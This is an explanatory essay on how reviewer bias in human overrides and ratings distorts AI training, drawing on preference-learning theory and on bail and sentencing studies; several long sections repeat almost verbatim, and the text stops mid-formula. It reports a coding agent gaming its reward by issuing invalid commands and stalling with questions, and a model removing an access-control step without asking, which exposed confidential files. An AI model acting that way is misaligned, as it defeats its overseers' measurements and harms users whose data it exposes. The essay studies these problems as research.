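# Reviewer bias in the human feedback used to train AI systems

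## What is an override, and how does an AI system learn from it?

AI systems now draft insurance decisions, recommend treatments, write code and answer customers. In many workplaces, a person checks the result before it takes effect and may accept it, change it or reject it. Many systems then learn from these responses, usually on the assumption that whoever changed the result had good reason to. Reviewer bias occurs when a person keeps changing the same kind of decision in the same way, the changes make the decisions worse, and the system learns to make the same changes itself.

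The AI system under review is the *agent*, and the person who checks, rates, edits or approves its output is the *reviewer*. An *approval* leaves the output unchanged, while an *override* rejects, reverses or edits it. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to let human overseers "disregard, override or reverse" the output. The article also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine, but has no matching clause about overriding too readily.

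### One decision and its record

Suppose an insurer's AI agent drafts a letter explaining why a policy covers a claim. A claims handler adds a qualification that the agent left out and sends the letter. Most companies keep only the final letter and perhaps a remark in a chat thread. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a fuller record. CHAP is an open standard, still a draft in June 2026, for recording how people and agents work on shared tasks. Its override record holds the agent's draft, the exact changes, the final version, the reviewer's name, a reason in the reviewer's own words, short tags for counting similar overrides, the policies that applied and the time.

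The record also has a yes-or-no field for whether the reviewer preserved the agent's intent. A handler who rewords the letter but keeps the decision to pay has refined the output, while one who changes the decision from "pay" to "refuse" has replaced it. Without this field, a log would show both as a draft followed by a different final version. Shahid and colleagues point out that the two call for different repairs. Frequent refinements suggest that the agent makes good decisions but explains them badly, perhaps because of a poor template. Frequent replacements suggest that it makes bad decisions or that the policy it works from is ambiguous. A count of overrides that combines the two will overstate how often the agent gets decisions wrong.

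The reviewer decides whether an edit preserves the original intent or makes a new decision, and the distinction can be fine. In the protocol's own sample record, a support worker makes a reply about a damaged order warmer and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit for the customer. The edit is marked as intent preserved, although one could fairly call a new offer of money a new decision.

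No field in the record shows whether the reviewer was right. Shahid and colleagues warn against automatically treating overrides as ground truth, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased, rushed or bound by local practice. Recording what happened next is one partial remedy. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a record for clinical AI that includes the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken, the clinician's identity, the payment contract and, weeks or months later, the patient's outcome.

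### Training on edits and preferences

The most direct way to learn from an override is to imitate it. The developer trains the agent to produce the reviewer's final text when given the same case. This treats the reviewer's version as a model answer, so it works only as well as the reviewer writes and judges. Developers can filter the edits before training on them, as Airbnb does.

A less demanding approach assumes only that the reviewer's version beats the agent's draft. The two versions then form a preference pair, with one text chosen and the other rejected. To learn from many such pairs, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its strength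 divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two texts with equal scores are each preferred half the time. If text A scores about 1.4 higher than text B, A has an 80% chance of being preferred. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A *reward model* learns these scores from human judgements. Its training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs. The agent then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

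*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, interprets these scores as measuring whatever the person giving the feedback actually used to choose, which may not be quality. If reviewers favour longer letters, length raises the score. The formula allows for some inconsistency, since the better text may lose some of the time, and occasional mistakes in both directions mostly shrink the gap between two scores. However, it cannot distinguish a consistent bias in one direction from a difference in quality.

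In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) studied people who correct a writing assistant's drafts for their own use, and found three kinds of training signal in a single edit. If y is the agent's draft and y′ is the user's final version, the agent can learn to imitate y′, to prefer y′ over y, and to reduce the amount of editing needed to turn y into y′. An approval is an edit of zero length, since y′ and y are the same.

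Two of the three signals use approvals. Imitation uses the approved draft as a text to copy, and the cost signal counts the approval as a case with zero cost. Approvals have no effect in preference training, because the draft and the final text are identical, so the gap between their scores is always zero and there is nothing to adjust. An agent that learns only from edit pairs therefore learns only from its overrides, even when approvals outnumber them ten to one.

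Misra and colleagues also show when edits fit the Bradley–Terry formula. They assume that the more an ideal agent would favour y′ over y, the more likely users are to change y into y′ than y′ into y. The probability that y′ is the preferred text then follows the logistic curve above, with the negative of the expected amount of editing as the score. Their ideal agent is roughly one whose drafts need the least editing by the user, without straying too far from the original model. That is a sensible target for the tone of someone's own emails, but an insurance claim has a right answer that does not depend on who reviews it. An agent handling claims could avoid all edits by agreeing with a reviewer who is wrong.

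In the experiments, a language model played a user with hidden tastes, such as bullet points or a professional greeting, and edited the agent's summaries and emails to match them. One simulated user enforced every taste in each edit, and another enforced only some. After training, the agent was tested on 200 new tasks with the thorough user. On summaries, the untrained agent needed edits equal to about 95% of the length of its drafts. Imitating the thorough user's edits cut this to 54%, but imitating the partial user's edits left it at 93%, because a half-corrected text is a poor example to imitate. Preference training did better than imitation on the partial edits (83%), but on the thorough edits it did worse than no training at all (108%). Training on both signals at once reduced the figure to 21% with thorough edits and 36% with partial ones. The experiments did not test training on the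 cost signal. The simulated users were also right about their own tastes by design, so the results don't show what happens when edits are mistaken.

Commercial products already learn from user responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer. Cursor releases a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the agent, tests it and releases the next version, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any case in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying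 questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor caught both problems and changed the reward. Such exploits tend to leave traces, such as a sudden fall in the number of edits. I would expect a prejudice shared among users to be harder to spot this way, because users would be happier with an agent that learned it.

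## What is an override, and how does an AI system learn from it?

AI systems now draft insurance decisions, recommend treatments, write code and answer customers. In many workplaces, a person checks the result before it takes effect and may accept, change or reject it. Many systems then learn from these responses, usually assuming that the person had good reason to change the result. That assumption fails in cases of reviewer bias, where a person keeps changing the same kind of decision in the same way, the changes make the decisions worse, and the system learns to make the same changes.

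The AI system under review is the *agent*, and the person who checks, rates, edits or approves its output is the *reviewer*. An *approval* leaves the output unchanged, while an *override* rejects, reverses or edits it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to ensure that human overseers can "disregard, override or reverse" the output. It also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine, but has no matching clause about overriding too readily.

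### One decision and its record

Suppose an insurer's AI agent drafts a letter explaining why a policy covers a claim. A claims handler adds a qualification that the agent left out and sends the letter. Often only the final letter survives, perhaps with a remark in a chat thread. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose an open standard, still a draft in June 2026, for recording how people and agents work on shared tasks. CHAP's override record holds the agent's draft, the exact changes, the final version, the reviewer's name, a reason in the reviewer's own words, short tags that make similar overrides easy to count, the policies that applied and the time.

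The record also has a yes-or-no field for whether the reviewer preserved the agent's intent. A handler who rewords the letter but keeps the decision to pay has refined the output, while one who changes the decision from "pay" to "refuse" has replaced it. Without this field, the log would show both only as a draft followed by a different final version. Shahid and colleagues point out that the two need different fixes. Frequent refinements suggest that the agent decides well but explains badly, perhaps because of an unclear template. Frequent replacements suggest that it decides badly or that the policy it works from is ambiguous. Counting both together as overrides overstates how often the agent gets decisions wrong.

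The reviewer decides whether an edit preserves the reply's intent or makes a new decision, and the difference can be small. In the protocol's sample record, a support worker makes a reply about a damaged order warmer and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit for the customer. The sample marks this as intent preserved, although one could fairly call a new offer of money a new decision.

The record of an override does not show whether the reviewer was right. Shahid and colleagues warn against automatically treating overrides as ground truth, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased, rushed or bound by local practice. Adding the eventual outcome to the record partly addresses this problem. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a record for clinical AI that includes the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept,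 modify or reject), the action taken, the clinician's identity, the payment contract and, weeks or months later, the patient's outcome.

### Training on edits and preferences

The most direct way to learn from an override is to imitate it. The developer trains the agent to produce the reviewer's final text when given the same case. This treats the reviewer's version as a model answer, so it works only as well as the reviewer writes and judges. Developers can filter the edits before training, as Airbnb does.

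A less demanding approach assumes only that the reviewer's version beats the agent's draft. The two versions then form a preference pair, with one text chosen and the other rejected. To learn from many such pairs, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

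P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If text A scores about 1.4 points higher, its chance rises to 80%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A *reward model* learns such scores from human judgements. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs. The agent then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

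*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, interprets these scores as reflecting whatever the person giving the feedback actually used to choose, which may not be quality. If reviewers favour longer letters, a letter's length raises its score. The formula allows for some inconsistency, since the better text may sometimes lose, and occasional mistakes in both directions mostly shrink the gap between two scores. But it cannot distinguish a consistent bias in one direction from a real difference in quality.

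An edit also shows how far apart the two versions are. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) studied users who correct a writing assistant's drafts for their own purposes, and drew three training signals from a single edit. If y is the agent's draft and y′ is the user's final version, then y′ is a text to imitate, the choice of y′ over y is a preference, and the amount of editing between them is a quantity the agent can learn to reduce. An approval is an edit of zero length, where y′ and y are the same.

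Imitation training uses approvals, because the system learns to copy the approved draft, and the cost signal records them as zero. Approvals have no effect in preference training, because the approved draft would be compared with itself, and the score gap would be zero, leaving nothing to adjust. An agent that learns only from edit pairs therefore learns from its overrides but not from its approvals, even when approvals outnumber overrides ten to one.

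Misra and colleagues also show when edits fit the Bradley–Terry formula. They assume that the more an ideal agent would favour y′ over y, the likelier users are to change y into y′ than the reverse. Preferences then follow the logistic curve above, with less expected editing in place of a higher score. But their ideal agent is, roughly, one that minimises the user's edits without straying too far from the original model. That is a sensible target for the tone of someone's own emails, but an insurance claim has a right answer that does not depend on who reviews it. An agent handling claims could avoid all edits by agreeing with a reviewer who is wrong.

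In their experiments, a language model played the user and edited summaries and emails to suit hidden tastes, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. One simulated user enforced every taste in each edit, and another enforced only some of them. After training, the agent faced 200 new tasks with the thorough user. On summaries, the untrained agent needed edits equal to about 95% of the length of its drafts. Imitating the thorough user's edits cut this to 54%, but imitating the partial user's edits left it at 93%, because a half-corrected text is a poor example to imitate. Preference training did better than imitation on the partial edits (83%), but on the thorough ones it was worse than no training (108%). Training on both signals brought the figure down to 21% and 36%, though on emails the combination did not beat preference training alone. The simulated users were always right about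 their own tastes, so the experiments don't test what happens when edits are mistaken.

Commercial products already learn from user responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer. Cursor releases a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the agent, tests it and releases the next version, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any case with an invalid command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code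 it hadn't written. Cursor caught both behaviors, the second of which had caused a steep fall in the number of edits, and changed the reward. A prejudice that many users share would be harder to catch this way, because an agent that learned it would have more satisfied users.

### Notes and permissions

An agent can also change without retraining if the developer stores the correction as a written note and supplies it on later tasks. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on coding agents, using 19 tasks and 29 user preferences drawn from real corrections. With no notes, six models satisfied 31.6% of the preferences on average. A memory system that retrieved past corrections raised this to 42.5%, and a full list of rules in the prompt raised it to 55.0%. Rules with a stated scope, combined with a check on the agent's work, reached 70.1%. The researchers' own system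 works out whether a correction should last and where it applies, and leaves a rule inactive if its meaning is unclear. However, the study measured whether agents did what the user asked, and an agent that follows corrections more faithfully will also follow more of the mistaken ones.

Notes can also affect unrelated work. In one case from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a note left over from deleting a scratch file led Opus 4.7 to remove an access-control step without asking in all ten runs. This opened confidential case files to every reader on the account. In another case, a user had asked for blunt criticism of their own arguments, and the resulting note led Sonnet 4.6 to mark down an olympiad proof that human graders had given full marks.

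Overrides can also determine how much an agent may do alone. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a framework, with control software called ADAPT, in which an agent earns authority one skill at a time. The agent starts by observing. With a person's permission, it moves on to drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, then to outputs that a person approves before they take effect, and finally to independent work under monitoring. Each promotion after the draft stage depends on the correction rate, which is the share of recent outputs that a human corrected. The rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier, any automatic quality scorer must agree, and a human must authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic if the rate climbs too high. CHAP has a similar sequence of shadow, trial and production modes, and its sample rule for promotion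 also caps the override rate.

Such rules use the correction rate as a stand-in for the error rate. Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate may come from a reviewer who has stopped checking, so they recommend occasionally planting test cases. They propose no similar safeguard against a reviewer who holds a competent agent back by correcting too much. Their small pilot scored output quality with an AI judge and did not test the promotion rule.

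### Why an override need not mean an error

An override that fixes a real error by the agent is a valid correction. But a reviewer may also override because they have private information (such as a phone call that was never recorded in the file), follow a different policy, have different tastes, are biased, or clicked the wrong button. A misclick is a random error and tends to average out over many judgements. The other causes can all produce *systematic disagreement*, in which a reviewer departs from the agent in the same direction on the same kind of case. A formal proof shows that the log alone is not always enough to distinguish these causes.

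Singh and colleagues sort clinicians' overrides into five types and handle each differently. If the clinician has private information, the system needs more data about the patient. Genuine clinical disagreement updates the reward model. Overrides for lack of time are discarded, and those that follow a clinic's protocol teach the system about the protocol. The remaining type is lack of skill or confidence, as when a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a recommended heart drug refers the patient to a cardiologist. In their illustration, experienced internists override this recommendation 15% of the time and early-career nurse practitioners 80%, and a system that learns only from the pooled rate of 55% may stop making a good recommendation. The scheme has not yet been validated, and clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so the system has to infer it. None of the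 five types covers bias. If a biased clinician had the same facts as the system, the override would most resemble genuine disagreement and so would update the reward model. Singh and colleagues do warn that their method can amplify bias shared by skilled clinicians.

A hypothetical insurer shows how large the distortion can be. Reviewers A and B each see 1,000 small-clinic claims and 1,000 others. The agent is wrong on 10% of each kind, so every batch of 1,000 contains 100 errors and 900 correct decisions. Both reviewers catch 80 of every 100 errors. A overrides 2% of correct decisions, and so does B, except on small-clinic claims, where B overrides 30%.

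| Reviewer and claims | Errors caught | Correct decisions overridden | All overrides | Share that are valid corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small clinics | 80 | 18 | 98 | 82% |
| A, other claims | 80 | 18 | 98 | 82% |
| B, small clinics | 80 | 270 | 350 | 23% |
| B, other claims | 80 | 18 | 98 | 82% |

A's override rate of 9.8% is close to the agent's true error rate, partly by luck, because the 20 errors A misses and the 18 correct decisions A overrides nearly cancel out. B overrides 35% of small-clinic claims. An analyst who pools the two reviewers and counts every override as an error will conclude that the agent got 448 of 2,000 small-clinic claims wrong, or 22.4%, when the true rate is 10%. On other claims the same method gives 9.8%. The agent therefore appears to do worse on small-clinic claims, and the company could search the agent's data or design for a cause that isn't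 there.

Reviewers A and B would score the same on a test of how many errors each catches, so the test would not reveal the problem. If a promotion rule allowed a correction rate of up to 15%, the agent could qualify to decide other claims alone, but not small-clinic claims. A preference dataset built from the overrides would contain 448 small-clinic pairs, and in 288 of them the rejected decision would be the correct one.

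## In what ways can a reviewer's bias shape an override?

The hypothetical insurer example doesn't explain why reviewer B overrides so many correct decisions on small-clinic claims. B may distrust small clinics, may expect the agent to get their claims wrong and read each file accordingly, or may handle most of them at the end of a tiring shift. A tired reviewer can also approve almost everything, which distorts the record without any overrides. The evidence on bias linked to a group of people includes court records covering more than a hundred thousand cases, while the effect of a reviewer's mood or strain is so far only a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

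### Who the case is about

In 2011, pretrial officers in Kentucky scored arrested people from 0 to 24 on twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had another case pending. The officers then told the judge whether the risk of rearrest or a missed court date was low, moderate or high. A law that took effect that June added a recommendation that judges not set money bail, a sum the defendant has to post to leave jail, if the risk was low or moderate. Judges could still set it, and often did. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

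Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the new law as a natural experiment. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after June 2011, so changes in their bail reflect other changes in the courts. Albright subtracted those changes from the changes among low- and moderate-risk defendants and attributed the remainder to the recommendation. Across 142,089 cases, the recommendation raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants but only 9.4 points among Black defendants. When Albright tested the difference directly, the estimate was 8 points, with a standard error of 3.5.

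Before the law took effect, judges treated Black and white defendants with the same score about equally. Even if judges had fully complied with the law, there would have been some gap, because Black defendants had higher scores on average and so qualified for leniency less often. Albright calculated that this would have made them 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

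Albright's analysis points mostly to differences between judges, rather than to individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently, as the cause of the racial difference in overrides. Once the calculation allowed each judge a separate response to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75% and lost statistical significance. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. If Black defendants' share of a judge's caseload was 10 points higher, the judge moved about 4 points less towards leniency, compared with an average move of 15. Megan Stevenson, a scholar who has studied the same reform, gave a different explanation when she described a 2019 Kentucky study to The Intercept (2020). She said, roughly, that judges took "moderate risk" as reassuring for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. Under either explanation, an agent trained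 on the pooled records of the whole state would learn that judges override leniency more often for Black defendants.

There are several reasons for caution about this result. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places expect less political protection from following a lenient recommendation, but does not test this directly. The link with caseload is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), omits the racial comparison. The comparison also shows systematic disagreement, but not that the overrides made decisions worse. Judges may have had private information, although it is hard to see why it would have started to favour white defendants in June 2011.

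Virginia offers better evidence of a racial gap among defendants who face the same judge. Since the early 2000s, its courts have used a risk score in sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, and a low score leads to a recommendation against jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people with this recommendation. In the online appendix to a later version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compared the sentences of Black and other defendants with the same risk score. They controlled for sex, marital status, employment and whether the defendant was under 23 throughout, and added further controls in stages.

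| What the comparison holds equal | How much longer Black defendants' sentences were |
|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% |
| Also the sentence that the state's guidelines recommend | 15% |
| Also the judge | 12% |
| Also a second risk score that uses race as a predictor | 13% |

(The percentages are conversions of the appendix's logarithmic estimates.)

Stevenson and Doleac built a second score that could use race to predict reoffending, to test whether judges who gave Black defendants longer sentences might be correcting an official score that understated their risk. The gap remained, as the last row shows. But this test depends on the second score's accuracy, which is limited. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the second score ranks the reoffender higher 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges could still know things that neither score captures.

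These figures are for sentence length, an indirect measure of overrides. A second Virginia study, by the management scholar Yi-Jen Ho, looked at the recommendations themselves in over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that judges declined recommended alternatives to jail more often for Black defendants, who received 6% fewer alternatives than similar white defendants and jail terms averaging a month longer. Ho also found that 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommended alternative, compared with about 26% when the judge chose jail instead. That might mean the overrides did harm, or that judges correctly picked out the riskier people.

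Virginia's judges were also harsher towards Black defendants before they had the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that adopting it changed racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool.

The same appendix shows an equally consistent departure from the score that few people would call a prejudice. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score and the same judge. Young people reoffend more, so by the standard of predicted risk this leniency is a mistake. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, and in the published paper Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret the departures as a sign that the judges had other objectives. An agent trained on these sentences would learn leniency towards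 the young and severity towards Black defendants in the same way, and distinguishing the two requires a decision about what sentencing is for.

Defendants may also differ in ways that court records don't show, and an experiment can remove those differences. In a study by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, summarised by Palo Alto University, 340 judges each sentenced a defendant in a written case. The researchers randomly varied whether the defendant was relatively rich or poor and whether the file included a risk assessment, and kept everything else the same. The assessment made judges less likely to jail the richer defendant and more likely to jail the poorer one. This is the cleanest evidence that judges use identical advice differently for different groups, although it concerns class rather than race and the cases were hypothetical.

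### What the reviewer already believes

A reviewer's opinion of the agent can affect what they find when they check its work. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in people who judge AI answers. Their main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability that each choice was correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

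The list did not help. Participants with the list answered 73% of questions correctly and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored above both groups' averages. Recchia and colleagues planned for enough participants to detect an improvement of about 8%, so they could have missed a smaller one. In the first of two waves of participants, the list made results slightly worse.

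GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants without the list averaged about 35.5. They must therefore have rejected slightly more right answers than wrong ones, so fewer than half of their overrides were valid corrections.

The evidence for confirmation bias is that both groups of participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and concluded that the AI must be correct. The research still had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

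But bias may not be the whole explanation. If a source is usually right and a search turns up nothing against it, trusting it somewhat more is reasonable. Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so no comparison group researched the questions without it. The questions were also very hard for non-experts. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged only 39% of the research questions it suggested likely to lead people towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues note that experts, easier tasks or better methods might produce different results.

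They also reanalysed a well-known 2022 study in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both people and chatbots working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they sent the chatbot no messages, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. This suggests that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. That strategy works while each side knows things the other does not, but it leaves the reviewer with less to contribute as the AI improves.

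People in these experiments started out favouring the AI, so any bias would have made them override it less often. It seems just as possible for bias to increase overrides. For example, a claims handler who expects the agent to get small-clinic claims wrong might treat an ambiguous invoice as proof of a mistake. The experiments did not test reviewers who began with a low opinion of the AI.

### The state the reviewer is in

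The same person may also judge differently from one week to the next. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this idea to the paid workers who compare AI outputs to produce training data for reward models. They define a rater's state as the person's current emotions, attention and self-regulation. This state differs from lasting traits such as cultural background, and it can affect ratings without involving people's preference for answers that agree with them. A *rater state shift* is a sustained change in this state under pressure from working conditions or outside events. It becomes a *rater state confound* when a recorded preference reflects the state instead of a stable judgement of quality.

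Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk adapt the Bradley–Terry formula by letting each score depend on the rater's state as well as on the text. The reward model then learns from the average of the resulting probabilities across the raters' states. Suppose that rested raters prefer a frank answer to a soothing one 60% of the time, and strained raters only 30% of the time. If one label in five comes from a strained rater, the frank answer wins 54% of comparisons. If half do, it wins 45%, and the reward model learns to score the soothing answer higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 45% more precise.

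Raters' states can bias the labels even if raters don't influence one another. The effect persists if working conditions push many raters in the same direction for a long time. If their states instead varied around a stable average, the effect would resemble random error and shrink as more labels were collected. If shared conditions also make raters' states rise and fall together, each extra label adds less new information than it appears to.

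This is still a hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is less for people who rank outputs. Strain might carry over when the same workers rotate between the two kinds of task. But public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier, and they often don't identify raters reliably.

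The paper makes five testable predictions and proposes an audit of public models, but reports no measured effect. The audit would look for "survival level emotional authenticity", the paper's term for a style that roughly amounts to quick and intense emotional validation. The measure still needs testing. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about raters, because a model could pick up a soothing style from other training data. Having the same people compare the same outputs when rested and when strained would be more convincing.

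### Errors that reviewers approve

Reviewers also introduce bias when they fail to make an override. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make this more likely. An agent working through a long task produces plans and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly stops to ask for permission. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the work, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

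Mitchell and colleagues worry that if developers train on these approvals and count each one as a success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs are harder to review carefully, so the next round of approvals would be even less reliable. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to evaluate a search engine's results, but they have to authorise an agent's actions while a long plan is still unfolding. Their position paper draws on other research into fatigue, overreliance and loss of skill, but it does not measure how often users approve errors or demonstrate the feedback loop in a working product.

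In a recent experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants had about 20 minutes to investigate each answer, far more than most people spend on a permission request, and still did no better than someone who approved everything. Approvals can therefore be unreliable labels even when the reviewer makes an effort.

Reviewers may also approve a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Real bail decisions in Kentucky provide evidence of this. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so judges hardly needed a tool to see that they were low-risk. Yet after the recommendation was introduced, the share of these defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. New information is unlikely to explain the rise. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, because its designers would take some of the blame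 if a released defendant committed another crime. The rise is well documented, but this explanation is an inference. If it is correct, an approval partly reflects how safe the reviewer felt agreeing with the recommendation.

Reviewer A at the hypothetical insurer approves 902 of every 1,000 claims, and 20 of those approvals (about 2%) are errors. If A gets tired and catches only 30 of the agent's errors instead of 80, A approves 952 claims, and 70 of those approvals (about 7%) are errors. A's override rate falls from 9.8% to 4.8%, so the agent appears to have halved its error rate, although its work hasn't changed. Missed errors always make the agent look better, so they don't average out as misclicks do.

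Mitchell and colleagues, like Weber and Taneja, recommend planting known errors. A company can also check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same. Another option is to ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's, which would also help with confirmation bias. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on whatever is measured.

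### Biases that differ between reviewers and biases they share

The right remedy depends on how many reviewers have the same bias. A reviewer's error on a certain kind of case can be written as

error = b + d + e

where b is the bias that all the reviewers share, d is this reviewer's own departure from the group, and e is random error. Collecting more judgements from one person averages out e but leaves b + d. Averaging over many people also shrinks d, because their individual departures tend to cancel, but b remains however many people take part.

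Most of the racial gap in Kentucky came from differences between judges. Court officials could find these differences by comparing how often judges set money bail for defendants with the same risk score. They could then retrain the judges who stood out, or adjust for each judge's *severity*, meaning how strict a reviewer is compared with others judging the same cases.

That comparison would miss most of the gap in Virginia. Taking account of the judge only reduced the gap from 15% to 12%, so most of it is between defendants who had the same judge. The 12% is an average that a minority of judges with very large gaps could produce, so it doesn't prove that all judges share the bias. To check whether they do, researchers would have to estimate each judge's racial gap as well as their overall strictness. If only some judges have a gap, the remedy can focus on them.

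Checking whether reviewers agree, the most common check on human labels, also cannot detect a bias they all share, because reviewers under the same strain could all make the same mistake. Detecting it takes evidence from outside the group, such as later outcomes, judgements by people in different conditions, or *trusted labels*, which are carefully established answers for a small set of cases. If the cause is fatigue, a company can also help the whole team by shortening shifts and reducing the number of permission requests, since replacing one tired reviewer with another on the same schedule would not help.

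## How often do human overrides correct a real error?

Later outcomes can reveal a bias that all the reviewers share, and researchers have used them to check overrides in courts, child protection, hiring, retail and medicine. They can rarely tell whether a particular override was correct, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Most of these studies instead estimate whether the overrides improved outcomes overall. In a study of bail, about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. But staff at a child-welfare hotline often noticed when a software fault gave them the wrong risk score.

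### Bail judges and their algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020 (the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same headline results). For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for the 16% of defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the people the tool would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released. These figures count people as detained if they could not pay bail.

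Bail suits this kind of study because the law gave these judges a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends) low. Virginia's sentencing judges, by contrast, could pursue several aims.

Judges also differ in severity. A strict judge who jails more people may see less misconduct without being any better at telling who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. The effect of judge j's overrides is then

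Δ(j) = M(j) − A(R(j))

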